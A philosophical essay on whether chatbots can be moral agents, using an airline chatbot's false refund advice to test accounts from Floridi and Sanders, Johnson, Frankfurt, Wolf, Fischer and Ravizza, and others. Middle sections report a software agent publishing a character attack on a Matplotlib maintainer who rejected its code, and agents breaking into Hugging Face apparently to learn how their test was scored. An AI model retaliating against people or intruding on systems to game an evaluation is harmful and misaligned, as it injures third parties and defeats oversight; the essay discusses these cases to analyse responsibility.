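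They define good and evil for such agents by a threshold. A function f turns the observables into a number, people choose a tolerance ε, and the agent is morally good as long as f never exceeds ε. For a program that filters email, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For an airline's chatbot, it could be the percentage of replies that misstate the refund rules. If ε is 1% and the chatbot gets 60 replies wrong out of 10,000, then f is 0.6% and the chatbot is morally good, although it has misled 60 people. If ε is zero, a single reply like the one Moffatt received makes it evil. The people who choose f and ε do all the moral evaluating, and the chatbot doesn't need to understand either one.

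Floridi and Sanders accept that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. They distinguish accountability, which for them means only being the source of something good or bad, from responsibility, which also requires the right mental states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so on their view he was accountable for it but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is likewise accountable for something good, even if the dog is only playing a game. Most writers on responsibility call someone "accountable" when others may blame or sanction them, but Floridi and Sanders leave blame and sanctions out of their definition. They propose repairing, isolating or deleting a program that does harm, and they compare this to building up a river's banks against floods, which does not punish the river.

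### A present-day chatbot on the three criteria

A present-day chatbot is obviously interactive, since it takes in messages and sends replies that affect people.

Whether a chatbot is autonomous depends on how much of it one observes. A plain chatbot does nothing until a user writes to it, so someone who sees only the messages never sees it change state unprompted. Someone who can also see the intermediate steps will notice it change state many times on its own before it replies, and a chatbot with tools may work for hours on one instruction. Because of sampling, it could also have replied differently to the same message. Floridi and Sanders count a nondeterministic program as free in the sense they need, but producing a different reply through sampling is not the same as choosing differently for a reason.

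Adaptability is the most doubtful of the three. Running a model doesn't change its weights, as Dai pointed out. Within one conversation, though, a chatbot seems to learn. A user who complains that its answers are too long will probably get shorter ones from then on, and to that user the rule has changed. An engineer sees the same network as before, working on a script that now includes a complaint. The engineer is like someone who has opened Menace's boxes. Developers may also train the next version on users' conversations, so the product's behavior can change over a year, but through the developers' decisions.

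A chatbot may well be an agent to its users but not to its engineers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* bases a reply to Floridi and Sanders on this difference. It considers programs that run on a table of rules, and argues that if nothing can modify the table, then from the designer's point of view the program is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A model with fixed weights resembles such a program while it is in use. The comparison isn't perfect, because no designer wrote the model's rules and none can simply read them off the weights.

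Making agency depend on how much an observer can see raises a further problem. A complete description of a human brain might show that learning there, too, comes down to fixed physical rules working on connections that change, but hardly anyone would conclude that people had stopped being agents. Floridi and Sanders could reply that people, too, are agents only at some levels of abstraction, but that is hard to believe about oneself. If people remain agents however well others understand how they work, then understanding how a chatbot works can't disqualify it either. There has to be some other difference, and the standard account proposes that it is acting for reasons.

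### Johnson's reply and Moor's four levels

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson defends the standard account. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) lists five conditions an action must meet to be open to moral evaluation. The agent must have an internal state of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. There must be an outward event, such as a bodily movement, and the internal state must cause it. The event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm.

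Johnson grants that computers meet all of these conditions except the one about the internal state. The pixels on a screen change, the computer's internal workings cause the change, and someone may suffer as a result. But in her view a computer has no mental states, and even if people decided to call its states mental, it would have no intention to act. In her example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John forms an intention to act and shoots her. Johnson traces the difference to John's freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious".

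People who think computers could be moral agents point out that some computers, like humans, are unpredictable. She answers that nobody can know whether this unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. This is a good reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it doesn't justify her conclusion that they can never be, because not knowing whether two things are alike doesn't show that they are different.

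Johnson's positive account doesn't depend on that conclusion. Unlike natural objects, computers were made by designers to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and users set them to work for some purpose. She discusses a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The people who designed and laid it never meant to kill this child, but it is in the field, and explodes under a child's weight, because of what they intended, so it would be a mistake to class it with a falling rock. She says the same of a program that attacks computers and learns to do so more efficiently, in ways its makers may be unable to follow. Their ignorance means they took a risk, but it doesn't make the program a separate actor. The designer, the program and the user act together, and Johnson thinks any level of abstraction that leaves out the people is the wrong one for asking about moral agency.

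For the same reason, she denies that computers are morally neutral and calls them moral entities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a milder example than a landmine. A search engine has to order its results, and that order influences what people get to read.

A chatbot is harder to fit into this account than a landmine. A landmine explodes because its designers built it to, but nobody at an airline wants its chatbot to invent a refund rule, and no engineer picked the weights that led it to do so. Johnson's answer is that programmers needn't specify every output and that a learning program learns as someone programmed it to. But parents also create and teach their children, who eventually are responsible for what they do. Human origin can't rule out agency by itself, so her case against chatbots being agents has to depend on their lack of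 intentions.

In the same year, the philosopher James Moor described four levels of ethical agent instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences. An *implicit ethical agent* has some ethical behaviour built into its design, like a cash machine that hands over the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do. A *full ethical agent* does this with the consciousness, intentionality and free will of an ordinary adult.

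The old Air Canada chatbot had an ethical impact and perhaps nothing more. A chatbot that developers have fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests is at least an implicit ethical agent. If it writes about whether a draft would mislead a grieving customer, and then changes the draft because of what it wrote, it begins to look like an explicit one. Floridi and Sanders would call a system with only an ethical impact a moral agent if it also met their three criteria. Johnson reserves the term for Moor's top level. According to premise 3, chatbots cannot evaluate what they do. Whether that is true depends mostly on whether they can be explicit ethical agents, the level just below Moor's top one.

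### Agency without intelligence

Nineteen years after his paper with Sanders, Floridi (2023) argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models such as ChatGPT don't reason or understand anything. They work statistically on the form of texts, but he thinks they can still do much of what people do by understanding the meaning. In his view, engineers have made systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. He contrasts ChatGPT with a sea wave, which affects the world but can't learn to affect it better. He says ChatGPT can, because reinforcement learning has improved its behaviour. But that learning took place in training, so the doubt about adaptability applies here too.

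Floridi's evidence that chatbots lack understanding comes from the winter of 2022–23, when ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Chatbots have since become far better at such puzzles. This progress makes it harder to defend the claim that they lack intelligence, but it is no reason to deny that they are agents.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects to both halves of the phrase. A language model produces nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and it produces little of value unless someone writes a good prompt and checks the result. So the agent, if there is one, is the pair of user and model, and this pair has plenty of intelligence because the user is part of it. She takes the idea of a collaborative agent from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons working under human supervision.

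This is quite a good description of someone drafting an essay with ChatGPT, but not of Moffatt. A customer asks an airline's chatbot about its refund rules because he doesn't know them, so he can't supervise the answer. It would be odd to call him part of the agent that misled him. One could treat the airline as the supervising partner instead, but companies use chatbots largely so that no employee has to read each reply.

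van Lier also argues that Floridi's concept of an agent is too broad to be useful, because it covers earthquakes. This is unfair to Floridi and Sanders, who mention the earthquake in order to explain why they need further criteria. A weaker version of her complaint does hold, because their criteria let in some surprising things. They themselves count a paint that changes its electrical properties when a structure vibrates as an agent at one level of abstraction. She prefers to say that an agent is something that things can be "up to". Her test case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs chemistry experiments and a robot carries them out. Compared with older equipment it seems autonomous, but next to a human chemist it may seem to be only a high grade of automation, since its training and its robot arm fix most of what it can try. She leaves the case open.

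AbuMusab, who developed his view partly with the philosopher John Symons, assumes that chatbots are agents and argues that they are also social agents because they can hold a conversation. He thinks this requires coherent and relevant replies, even to unforeseen remarks, over a reasonable length of time and with a success rate of perhaps 70% or more, but not beliefs or intentions. As evidence, he cites a test by Ruis and colleagues of how well models understand remarks that imply more than they state. For example, if John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party and she says that she has to babysit, he should understand that she isn't coming. GPT-4 interpreted 84% of such exchanges correctly, compared with about 86% to 92% for people and 40% to 68% for most other models of the time.

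AbuMusab opposes what he calls threshold accounts, which require a full set of mental capacities before anything counts as a social agent. These capacities occur together in people, but he thinks chatbots show that something can have some of them without the others, and that social agency has many dimensions and comes in degrees. Even if he is right, chatbots might not be moral agents in the strict sense, a question he leaves aside.

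The newest systems, usually called AI agents, may work for a long time without anyone watching, which makes it less natural to describe them as a user's partner in conversation. One can still argue that their goals are their users' goals, since the user wants a program fixed or a trip booked and the system wants nothing. The term "surrogate agents", from Johnson and Powers's *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, suits this view. But having goals that come from users doesn't show that an AI agent fails to act, because human employees also spend their days on goals someone else has given them, and they certainly act. Employees, however, took the job for reasons of their own and can refuse, so the argument does support Shanahan's narrower point that an AI agent doesn't act for itself.

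AI agents also choose intermediate goals that their users never mentioned. For example, an agent asked for a cheap flight might book one with a nine-hour overnight layover. The ultimate goal may still be the user's, but someone or something else chose the means, and the means often cause the harm.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In early 2026, a software agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent then published a post online attacking his character. He had to deal with the attack regardless of what kind of thing had published it.

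On the standard account, publishing the post was the agent's action only if the agent meant to do something by it, such as shaming the maintainer into changing his mind. If the agent had no beliefs or desires, it did nothing, and we have to look for a person whose action it was. If an operator told it to write the post, the action was clearly the operator's. If the operator only started the system and left it alone, the operator started it intentionally but may have attacked the maintainer unintentionally, without knowing he existed, much as the man at the light switch alerted the burglar without meaning to.

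Philosophers who accept goal-directed behaviour as agency can say that the software agent acted, so long as the post served one of its goals. For Floridi and Sanders, it also looks like a moral agent, at least to an outside observer who saw it change its approach after a rejection. It was the source of a harm, and the remedy is to modify it or switch it off. Johnson would focus on whoever built and launched it, and on the risk they took if they couldn't predict what it would do. Van Lier's idea of a collaborative agent is of little help if the human wasn't supervising. AbuMusab can add a point the others miss, that publicly accusing a person of bad behaviour is a social act. It hurts because readers understand it as an accusation, which they may do whether or not a mind is behind it.

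In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It found that the attack seemed motivated mainly by an effort to understand how the agents' test was scored. Johnson wrote in 2006 that a machine's behaviour can't be explained by its reasons, but investigators now routinely explain what a system did by what it was trying to achieve, because often no other explanation helps them predict what it will do next. They may only be taking Dennett's intentional stance, as people do towards their phones, though a phone's supposed thoughts explain very little of what it does. As such explanations get more detailed and accurate, it becomes harder to insist that they are only a manner of speaking.

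### How far the quarrel is about a word

Much of Johnson's dispute with Floridi and Sanders is over the term "moral agent". All three agree that computers help and harm people, that it makes sense to assess and correct what computers do, and that nobody should blame a computer. Instead of attributing moral agency to artefacts, Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for anything with moral implications in a network of people and things. A chatbot that gives false advice about refunds is a moral factor. Floridi and Sanders could accept that description by giving up only the term "moral agent".

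Floridi and Sanders would still disagree with Johnson about how to respond when something goes wrong. They think it can be right to deal with the program directly, partly because so many people contribute to modern software that it may be impossible to find one who is answerable for the fault. Johnson thinks that anyone who considers the program apart from its makers and users has misunderstood what happened. An airline that followed Floridi and Sanders might correct its chatbot and consider the matter closed, while one that followed Johnson would also have to ask why it gave customers an unreliable chatbot.

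The disagreement about intentions also can't be settled by choosing a definition, because a chatbot either has states that work enough like beliefs and aims for its behaviour to count as intentional, or it doesn't. Brey allows that future robots may deliberate about morality, though he expects them to lack other features that full agents need. If a chatbot can deliberate in this way, the toddler is no longer a good comparison, because toddlers can't explain what is wrong with shredding someone's papers.

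None of these accounts implies that a chatbot is to blame because it causes harm. Floridi and Sanders come closest to basing moral agency on effects, and they do so by removing responsibility from the concept. Their view therefore contradicts the argument's conclusion, that chatbots are not moral agents, only if "moral agent" is used in their sense. It doesn't contradict premise 2, and even supports it a little, since they also hold that an agent needs the right mental states before anyone can hold it responsible.

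## What theories of moral responsibility mean by evaluation and judgement

Philosophers disagree about which capacity makes most adults, but not storms, open to blame. Some focus on how a person's desires and values are arranged, and others on whether the person can tell right from wrong or can change course when there is a reason to. A chatbot might have one of these capacities and lack the rest, so nobody can assess premise 2 without specifying which capacity it refers to.

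### Wanting, valuing and strong evaluation

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that persons differ from other animals that want things and make choices because persons also have second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or finish some work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. The kind that matters to Frankfurt is the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He mentions a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants the craving but doesn't want to act on it, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

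Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The first hates his addiction and fights it, so when he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will. The second takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a class that also includes very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires. The third is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He couldn't have refrained, but Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking the drug, because the desire that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by.

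A wanton may plan carefully how to get the drug, and Frankfurt allows that he may have "rational faculties of a high order". Skill in working out how to reach a goal would therefore not show that a chatbot is more than a wanton. But Frankfurt doesn't require moral judgement for a second-order volition, which is only a preference that a person can form on a whim. Suppose an airline clerk wants both to get through her queue quickly and to be accurate, and hopes that the wish for accuracy will win. She has a second-order volition whether she cares about the customers or only about looking competent. It is natural to conclude from Frankfurt's view that wantons can't be blamed, though he doesn't write this himself. He holds that people are responsible only for what they do of their own free will, which he explains partly as having the will they want.

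In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so adding it to a conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had written that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thinks this is either arbitrary or an admission that a desire gets its authority from the commitment rather than from the orders of desire. He says that people who deliberate usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should win.

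Watson therefore distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson defines a person's valuational system as the considerations that, combined with beliefs about the facts, yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move the person to act. A free agent can turn values into action, and to call something a free agent "presupposes it to be a being that makes judgments of this sort". This is close to premise 2, although Watson is writing about freedom and mentions responsibility mainly in connection with it.

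Watson explains the difference between valuing and reasoning with decision theory, in which an act's score is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the clerk can answer a refund question from memory, and be right 90% of the time, or look up the rule. She gives a quick correct answer a value of 10, a slower checked answer 8, and misleading a customer −30. Answering from memory scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, which is less than 8, so she looks up the rule. A colleague who doesn't mind misleading customers replaces −30 with 0, gets a score of 9, and answers from memory, though both have calculated correctly. Watson attributes to David Hume the view that reason only does such calculations. He broadly shares Plato's view that reason also decides what the outcomes are worth. On that view, a being that only calculated with values someone had entered for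 it would not be making the judgements Watson has in mind.

A person can use evaluative language about something without valuing it. Someone brought up never to divorce may go on thinking "divorce is wicked", and feel guilty at the idea, long after ceasing to see any reason to stay married. Watson says that such a person doesn't value staying married, because the attitude now comes only from upbringing. It also counts against someone's claim to value a thing if they are never inclined to act on it. Watson admits that few people have a complete and articulate system of values, so he requires only long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

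Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, requires a richer kind of evaluation. He grants that his dog "evaluates" a steak positively, and that a person who puts off lunch to swim also evaluates. He calls this person a simple weigher. A strong evaluator also judges the desires themselves to be noble or base, worthy or unworthy. A simple weigher gives up one thing for another because circumstances prevent having both. When a strong evaluator is tempted to run away but stays because running would be cowardly, the conflict between running and being brave doesn't depend on circumstances, since being brave partly means resisting that temptation.

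Strong evaluation requires contrasting terms such as "brave" and "cowardly", but using them isn't enough. Taylor considers someone who must choose between staying with his sick mother and taking a holiday on the Riviera. He might find himself saying "I owe it to my mother", Taylor writes, "but this is surely not what it is to assent." Taylor doesn't spell out what assent adds, except that it can't be an arbitrary leap. If people simply chose their obligations, as Sartre held, they could escape any moral dilemma by cancelling one of the claims on them. For Taylor, people evaluate by trying to put into words an unclear sense of what matters. Because the words can distort that sense, people can always look again, which makes them partly responsible for their evaluations as well as for living up to them.

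Strong evaluation would be a lot to require before blaming anyone for bad refund advice. A shallow clerk who weighed only convenience would still seem to be at fault for misleading Moffatt. Taylor can accept this, because he wanted to explain what it is to be a self, which may take more than being open to blame. Using strong evaluation as the test in premise 2 makes it easier to exclude chatbots, but it also excludes some people whom almost everyone holds responsible.

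### Seeing that something is wrong

Frankfurt, Watson and Taylor all connect responsibility or freedom with a deeper part of the agent, which philosophers often call the real or deep self. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) argues that responsibility also requires sanity, which means being able to know what one is doing and to recognise right and wrong. Her example is JoJo, whose father is a cruel dictator and brings him up to share his values. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned and tortured, and when he reflects on his life he wants to be exactly the man he is. Wolf still thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. A further level of reflection wouldn't change this, since he would approve of himself at that level too.

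Wolf relied on readers to share her verdict, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's intuitions about JoJo don't seem to support it. This weakens the example as evidence for her condition but doesn't refute the condition, because people who blame JoJo may assume he could have seen the truth if he had tried. Some philosophers still side with Wolf. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* argues that standard deep-self views wrongly count people like JoJo as responsible and wrongly excuse others. One of those others may be a clerk who believes in checking the rules but can't be bothered today and sends a guess. The guess goes against her values, but few people would excuse her for that reason.

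In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace argues that holding people responsible means holding them to moral demands, which is unfair if they lack the general powers needed to meet those demands. They must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons, and to regulate their behaviour by them. Grasping a principle takes more than repeating it on cue. A clerk who grasps that lying is wrong should be able to work out, without being told, that a confident guess can hurt a customer just as badly. A clerk who is tired or distracted usually still has these powers, so her lapse doesn't exempt her. Wallace ties the demands to emotions such as resentment, which Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962).

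T. M. Scanlon is less concerned with whether people can recognise the right moral reasons. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he describes judgement-sensitive attitudes, which an ideally rational person would form when she judged that there was sufficient reason for them and lose when she judged that there wasn't. Beliefs and intentions are judgement-sensitive, but hunger isn't, because it persists after one decides there is no reason to eat. Judgement-sensitive attitudes show what a person counts as a reason, so other people can ask her to defend them and criticise her if she can't. On this view JoJo is open to serious moral criticism, because his cruelty shows that he thinks his victims' suffering doesn't matter.

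Angela Smith extends this approach to things that people don't choose. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) she discusses forgetting a close friend's birthday. The person didn't decide to forget, but what people remember and notice depends largely on what they think important, so the friend can reasonably ask for an explanation. The judgement in such a case can be a standing tendency to treat some things as important and overlook others, and may never have been a conscious thought. Even if the careless clerk never told herself that accuracy doesn't matter, the fact that it didn't occur to her to check may show something about how much weight she gave to the customer's money.

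### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a responsible agent must have what they call guidance control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with a driver who turns right in the usual way, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He couldn't have sent the car left, but he did guide it to the right, which he would not have done if a seizure had made him jerk the wheel. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how an act actually came about and doesn't require that the agent could have done otherwise.

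An agent has guidance control of an act if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the act came about, such as ordinary deliberation. To test its responsiveness, one holds the mechanism fixed and considers what the agent would recognise and do in other situations where there were good reasons to act differently. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza start from their earlier, simpler proposal, which requires only one possible reason that would change the agent's behaviour. That would include people who respond only to something bizarre, such as a clerk who would never check a refund rule unless the customer's name began with Q. Their finished account therefore separates recognising reasons from acting on them, and is much stricter about the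 first than the second.

Regular receptivity, the requirement on recognition, means that the agent, using the same mechanism, would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern that fits reality and includes some moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an outside interviewer who asks the agent about a range of cases and checks whether the answers make sense together. A clerk who thinks a possible loss of $500 is reason enough to check the rule should think the same of a $1,000 loss. If she would see a reason to check for someone whose grandmother had died but not for someone whose grandfather had, the interviewer would have trouble understanding her.

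The requirement on action is only weak reactivity. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent, having sufficient reason to do otherwise, does so for that reason. In a hundred versions of Moffatt's enquiry, each with sufficient reason to look up the rule, a clerk might see the reason in 85, in a pattern the interviewer can follow, and act on it in only one. Fischer and Ravizza would count her as moderately reasons-responsive. They defend this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. When the clerk sees a reason and ignores it, they would attribute this to weakness rather than inability.

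Alfred Mele objected that the theory requires too little for moral responsibility. His example, described in *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), is an extreme agoraphobic whom the theory counts as morally responsible when he isn't. The man would leave his house if it were on fire, but he can't bring himself to go next door for his daughter's wedding. His reaction to a fire doesn't show that he could have reacted to the wedding. Fischer has since written that he could give up the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any, without losing his main conclusions. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) softens the problem by extending the account so that people can be more or less responsible. The agoraphobic might then deserve less blame than someone who stayed at home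 to watch television.

For guidance control, the mechanism that produces an action must be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons, because someone could secretly install a reasons-responsive mechanism in a person by hypnosis or brain stimulation. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves seeing themselves as agents whose choices affect the world. Fischer writes that "one actually has to have the relevant constellation of beliefs," so a chatbot would not meet the condition just by writing "I take full responsibility." Ownership is also among the parts of the account that Fischer would be prepared to revise, so an argument against chatbots being moral agents would be fairly weak if it depended on this condition alone.

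Fischer wanted people's responsibility not to depend on what physicists discover. If the laws of nature turned out to hold with 99% probability instead of 100%, he says, nobody should conclude that people had gained or lost responsibility. By the same reasoning, whether a chatbot draws its words at random or always takes the most probable one doesn't affect whether it has guidance control.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

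These philosophers disagree partly because they don't all mean the same thing by "responsible". In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that answerability is a third sense.

An act is attributable to a person if it expresses her own values or character, so that others can call her generous or careless because of it. She has to value or care about things, but she doesn't have to be able to justify what she cares about. A father may remain devoted to a son who has betrayed him and admit that he can think of no reason for it, but we can still learn something about him from his devotion.

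A person is answerable for an act if others can properly ask her to justify it. She must be able to weigh the reasons for and against what she did and compare it with the alternatives. Anscombe's question of why someone is doing something is a request for the agent's reason, and holding someone answerable also means expecting that reason to be a good one. Scanlon and Smith treat answerability as the central sense of responsibility, while Shoemaker denies that it covers everything we attribute to people, such as a father's devotion.

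Accountability makes it appropriate to blame or sanction someone. To be accountable, a person has to understand what others may morally demand of her and be able to comply. Wallace's powers are requirements for accountability. The conclusion of the argument about chatbots is also about accountability, because it concerns blame. So even if a chatbot had something like a character and gave good reasons for its replies, the conclusion could still be true.

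Fischer thinks his conditions apply to any plausible concept of responsibility, whether it is based on reactive attitudes, moral judgements about a person or the demand for an explanation. That seems too optimistic if these senses of responsibility require different capacities. The best evidence that they do comes from people who appear to be responsible in one sense but not another.

### Four human cases

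Philosophers have usually tested these accounts on people who seem to lack some ability. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) objects that philosophers typically frame disability, especially neurological disability, as a full or partial absence of responsible agency. Looking at how a particular act came about is safer than drawing conclusions from a diagnosis. For example, a person with epilepsy may be as responsible as anyone else for everything she does between seizures.

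Suppose a clerk has a seizure, and her hand hits the key that sends a half-written, misleading reply. She has every capacity described so far, but she isn't to blame, because none of them played a part in sending it. This is consistent with Premise 2, which is only that responsibility requires the capacity. The act must also come from the capacity, or at least be under its control. By the same standard, a chatbot's ability to evaluate refund advice very well when asked would not make it responsible for advice it sent through a process its evaluations couldn't affect.

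The toddler who shreds a customer's papers may show some ingenuity in getting the machine to work. Frankfurt would call the toddler a wanton, and Wallace would say the toddler does not yet grasp moral reasons. It is harder to say what a seven-year-old lacks. Strawson writes that parents cannot treat young children purely as things to be managed or as full participants in moral life, and that the right mixture keeps shifting as the children grow. In his words, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." This supports the idea that responsibility comes in degrees, and suggests that children become able to meet moral demands partly because adults make those demands a little too early.

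The psychopath in philosophy is a simplified figure, and real people with the diagnosis vary. He reasons well and knows which acts other people call wrong, but their suffering gives him no reason to avoid those acts. If he also wants to be ruthless, he meets Frankfurt's condition. Watson suggests in a footnote that the idea of a wanton may help to explain psychopathy, though it would fit an impulsive psychopath better than this one. Wolf would excuse him if he can't recognise right and wrong. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he fails the test of regular receptivity if he can't recognise any moral reasons, however good he is at recognising other kinds of reasons. Strawson holds that people don't see someone with no moral sense as a morally responsible agent. Scanlon disagrees, because he sees the psychopath's contempt for other people's interests as a very clear ground for moral criticism.

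In Shoemaker's terms, the psychopath's cruelty may well be attributable to him, and he can perhaps answer for some of his choices, but it is doubtful whether he is accountable if he can't understand the demand he has violated. The case also suggests that knowing what people call wrong may not be the capacity premise 2 requires. If it were, the psychopath would fully have that capacity, and his responsibility wouldn't be puzzling. He knows that others would call an act wrong, but doesn't treat this, or the harm itself, as a reason against it. A chatbot that correctly labels replies as misleading has so far shown only the kind of knowledge the psychopath has.

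The last case is a clerk who has answered refund questions for ten years. The airline changed the rule last month and told her, but today she types the old rule out of habit. She doesn't judge anything at that moment, yet she is open to blame. Frankfurt allows for this, since he says some people are moved by kindness, as they want to be, without any forethought. Julia Annas similarly says that virtue can be as automatic as a practical skill without being mindless. Snellen (2023), writing about people who act against their better judgement, finds this account of virtue attractive but denies that weakness of will is like a skill. Habits can still be intelligent, though, and the clerk's is intelligent if the right remark would interrupt it. If Moffatt had replied that the linked page gave the opposite rule, she would have stopped and looked.

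If no such remark could have stopped her, her reply would look more like the result of the seizure. Any blame would then have to be for something earlier, such as ignoring the notice. The case confirms that premise 2 requires only a capacity, not its use on every occasion. Testing whether a chatbot has that capacity therefore means looking at what it would do if the facts or the objections were different. But on Fischer and Ravizza's test, if habit and deliberation are two mechanisms, the clerk's skill in deliberating doesn't show that her habit responds to reasons, so one has to test the habit separately. The same problem arises for a chatbot that can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first.

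### The requirements applied to the refund advice

Suppose again that a present-day chatbot told Moffatt he could apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Some of the requirements below concern what the chatbot would recognise and do in a range of cases, which experiments can at least provide evidence about. Others concern what it wants, values or believes about itself, and its words and behaviour are harder to interpret as evidence of these. Fischer and Ravizza's account includes both kinds of requirement.

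| Account | What a chatbot would have to be able to do | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Have desires, and want a particular desire to be the one that moves it | Want its desire to be accurate, and not its desire to please, to determine what it tells Moffatt |
| Watson | Judge what is worth doing by values of its own, and turn that judgement into action | Judge the true rule to be worth more to Moffatt than a quick or welcome answer, and reply accordingly |
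| Taylor | Judge its own desires as worthy or unworthy, assent to that judgement and be able to reconsider it | Regard it as shabby to want to fob off a grieving customer with a guess, and mean this when it says so |
| Wolf | Know what it is doing, and recognise right and wrong | Understand that someone may spend money because of its reply, and see that it is wrong to mislead him |
| Wallace | Grasp moral reasons, apply them to new cases and regulate its behaviour by them | Work out that the duty not to mislead covers an unchecked refund rule, and hold back the reply because of it |
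| Scanlon and Smith | Have attitudes that depend on its judgements about reasons | Give Moffatt's possible loss some weight in deciding whether to check, and defend or revise that weight if he objects |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, some of them moral; act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case; and own the mechanism | By the same process that produced the reply, recognise when the rule needs checking and, in at least one such case, check it for that reason; also see itself as responsible for what this process sends |

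## Arguments that a language model cannot judge

Finding out which reasons a chatbot recognises in a range of cases requires experiments. Some philosophers think these experiments are unnecessary because what engineers know about language models, or what philosophers know about judging, already shows that a chatbot can't judge.

### Keshet on sampling and choosing

A common argument starts from the mechanism: a language model only predicts the next token, so it can't be judging anything. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts this bluntly. It equates a model's "judgment" with a probability distribution over next tokens, and adds that the model can defend this judgment only by generating more plausible text. People also defend their judgements by producing more words, so the objection has to be that a model's words come about in the wrong way. Keshet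 tries to explain what is wrong with it, in an argument with four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To make such commitments, an agent needs both intrinsic intentionality and an ability to perform self-attributed actions.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack this free will.

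It follows that they can't be morally responsible. (Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network.)

Keshet supports premise 1 by contrasting his seizure example with deliberate deception. A person who deceives someone has committed herself to a course of action, which she can later defend or disown.

In premise 2, "intentionality" is the philosophical term for the way thoughts are about things. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic (others say original) and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own. For example, a person who intends to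 keep a promise knows what she has committed herself to and can later recognise if she has failed.

The conclusion follows without premise 3, which mainly rules out the idea that unpredictability is a form of freedom. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and an example with invented numbers shows how sampling relates to it.

Suppose a customer asks whether he can claim the bereavement fare after his trip, and the true answer is no. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "No" 0.3. After "Yes", it continues "you have 90 days" with a probability of 0.9, and after "No", it continues "you must apply before you fly" with a probability of 0.8. The false reply therefore has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the true one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. To pick the first word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Yes" if the number is below 0.7. Whether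 the customer is misled depends largely on this draw, since 0.42 would produce "Yes" and 0.85 would produce "No".

Keshet is right that the draw isn't a choice, because nothing about the customer or the refund rule explains why the program drew one number and not the other. A clerk who judged that the answer was no would have ruled out yes. If she noticed that she had told one customer yes and the next no, she would have to retract one of the answers. Of every thousand customers, the program sends about 630 a false reply and 240 a true one, and the sampling includes no check for contradictions between replies.

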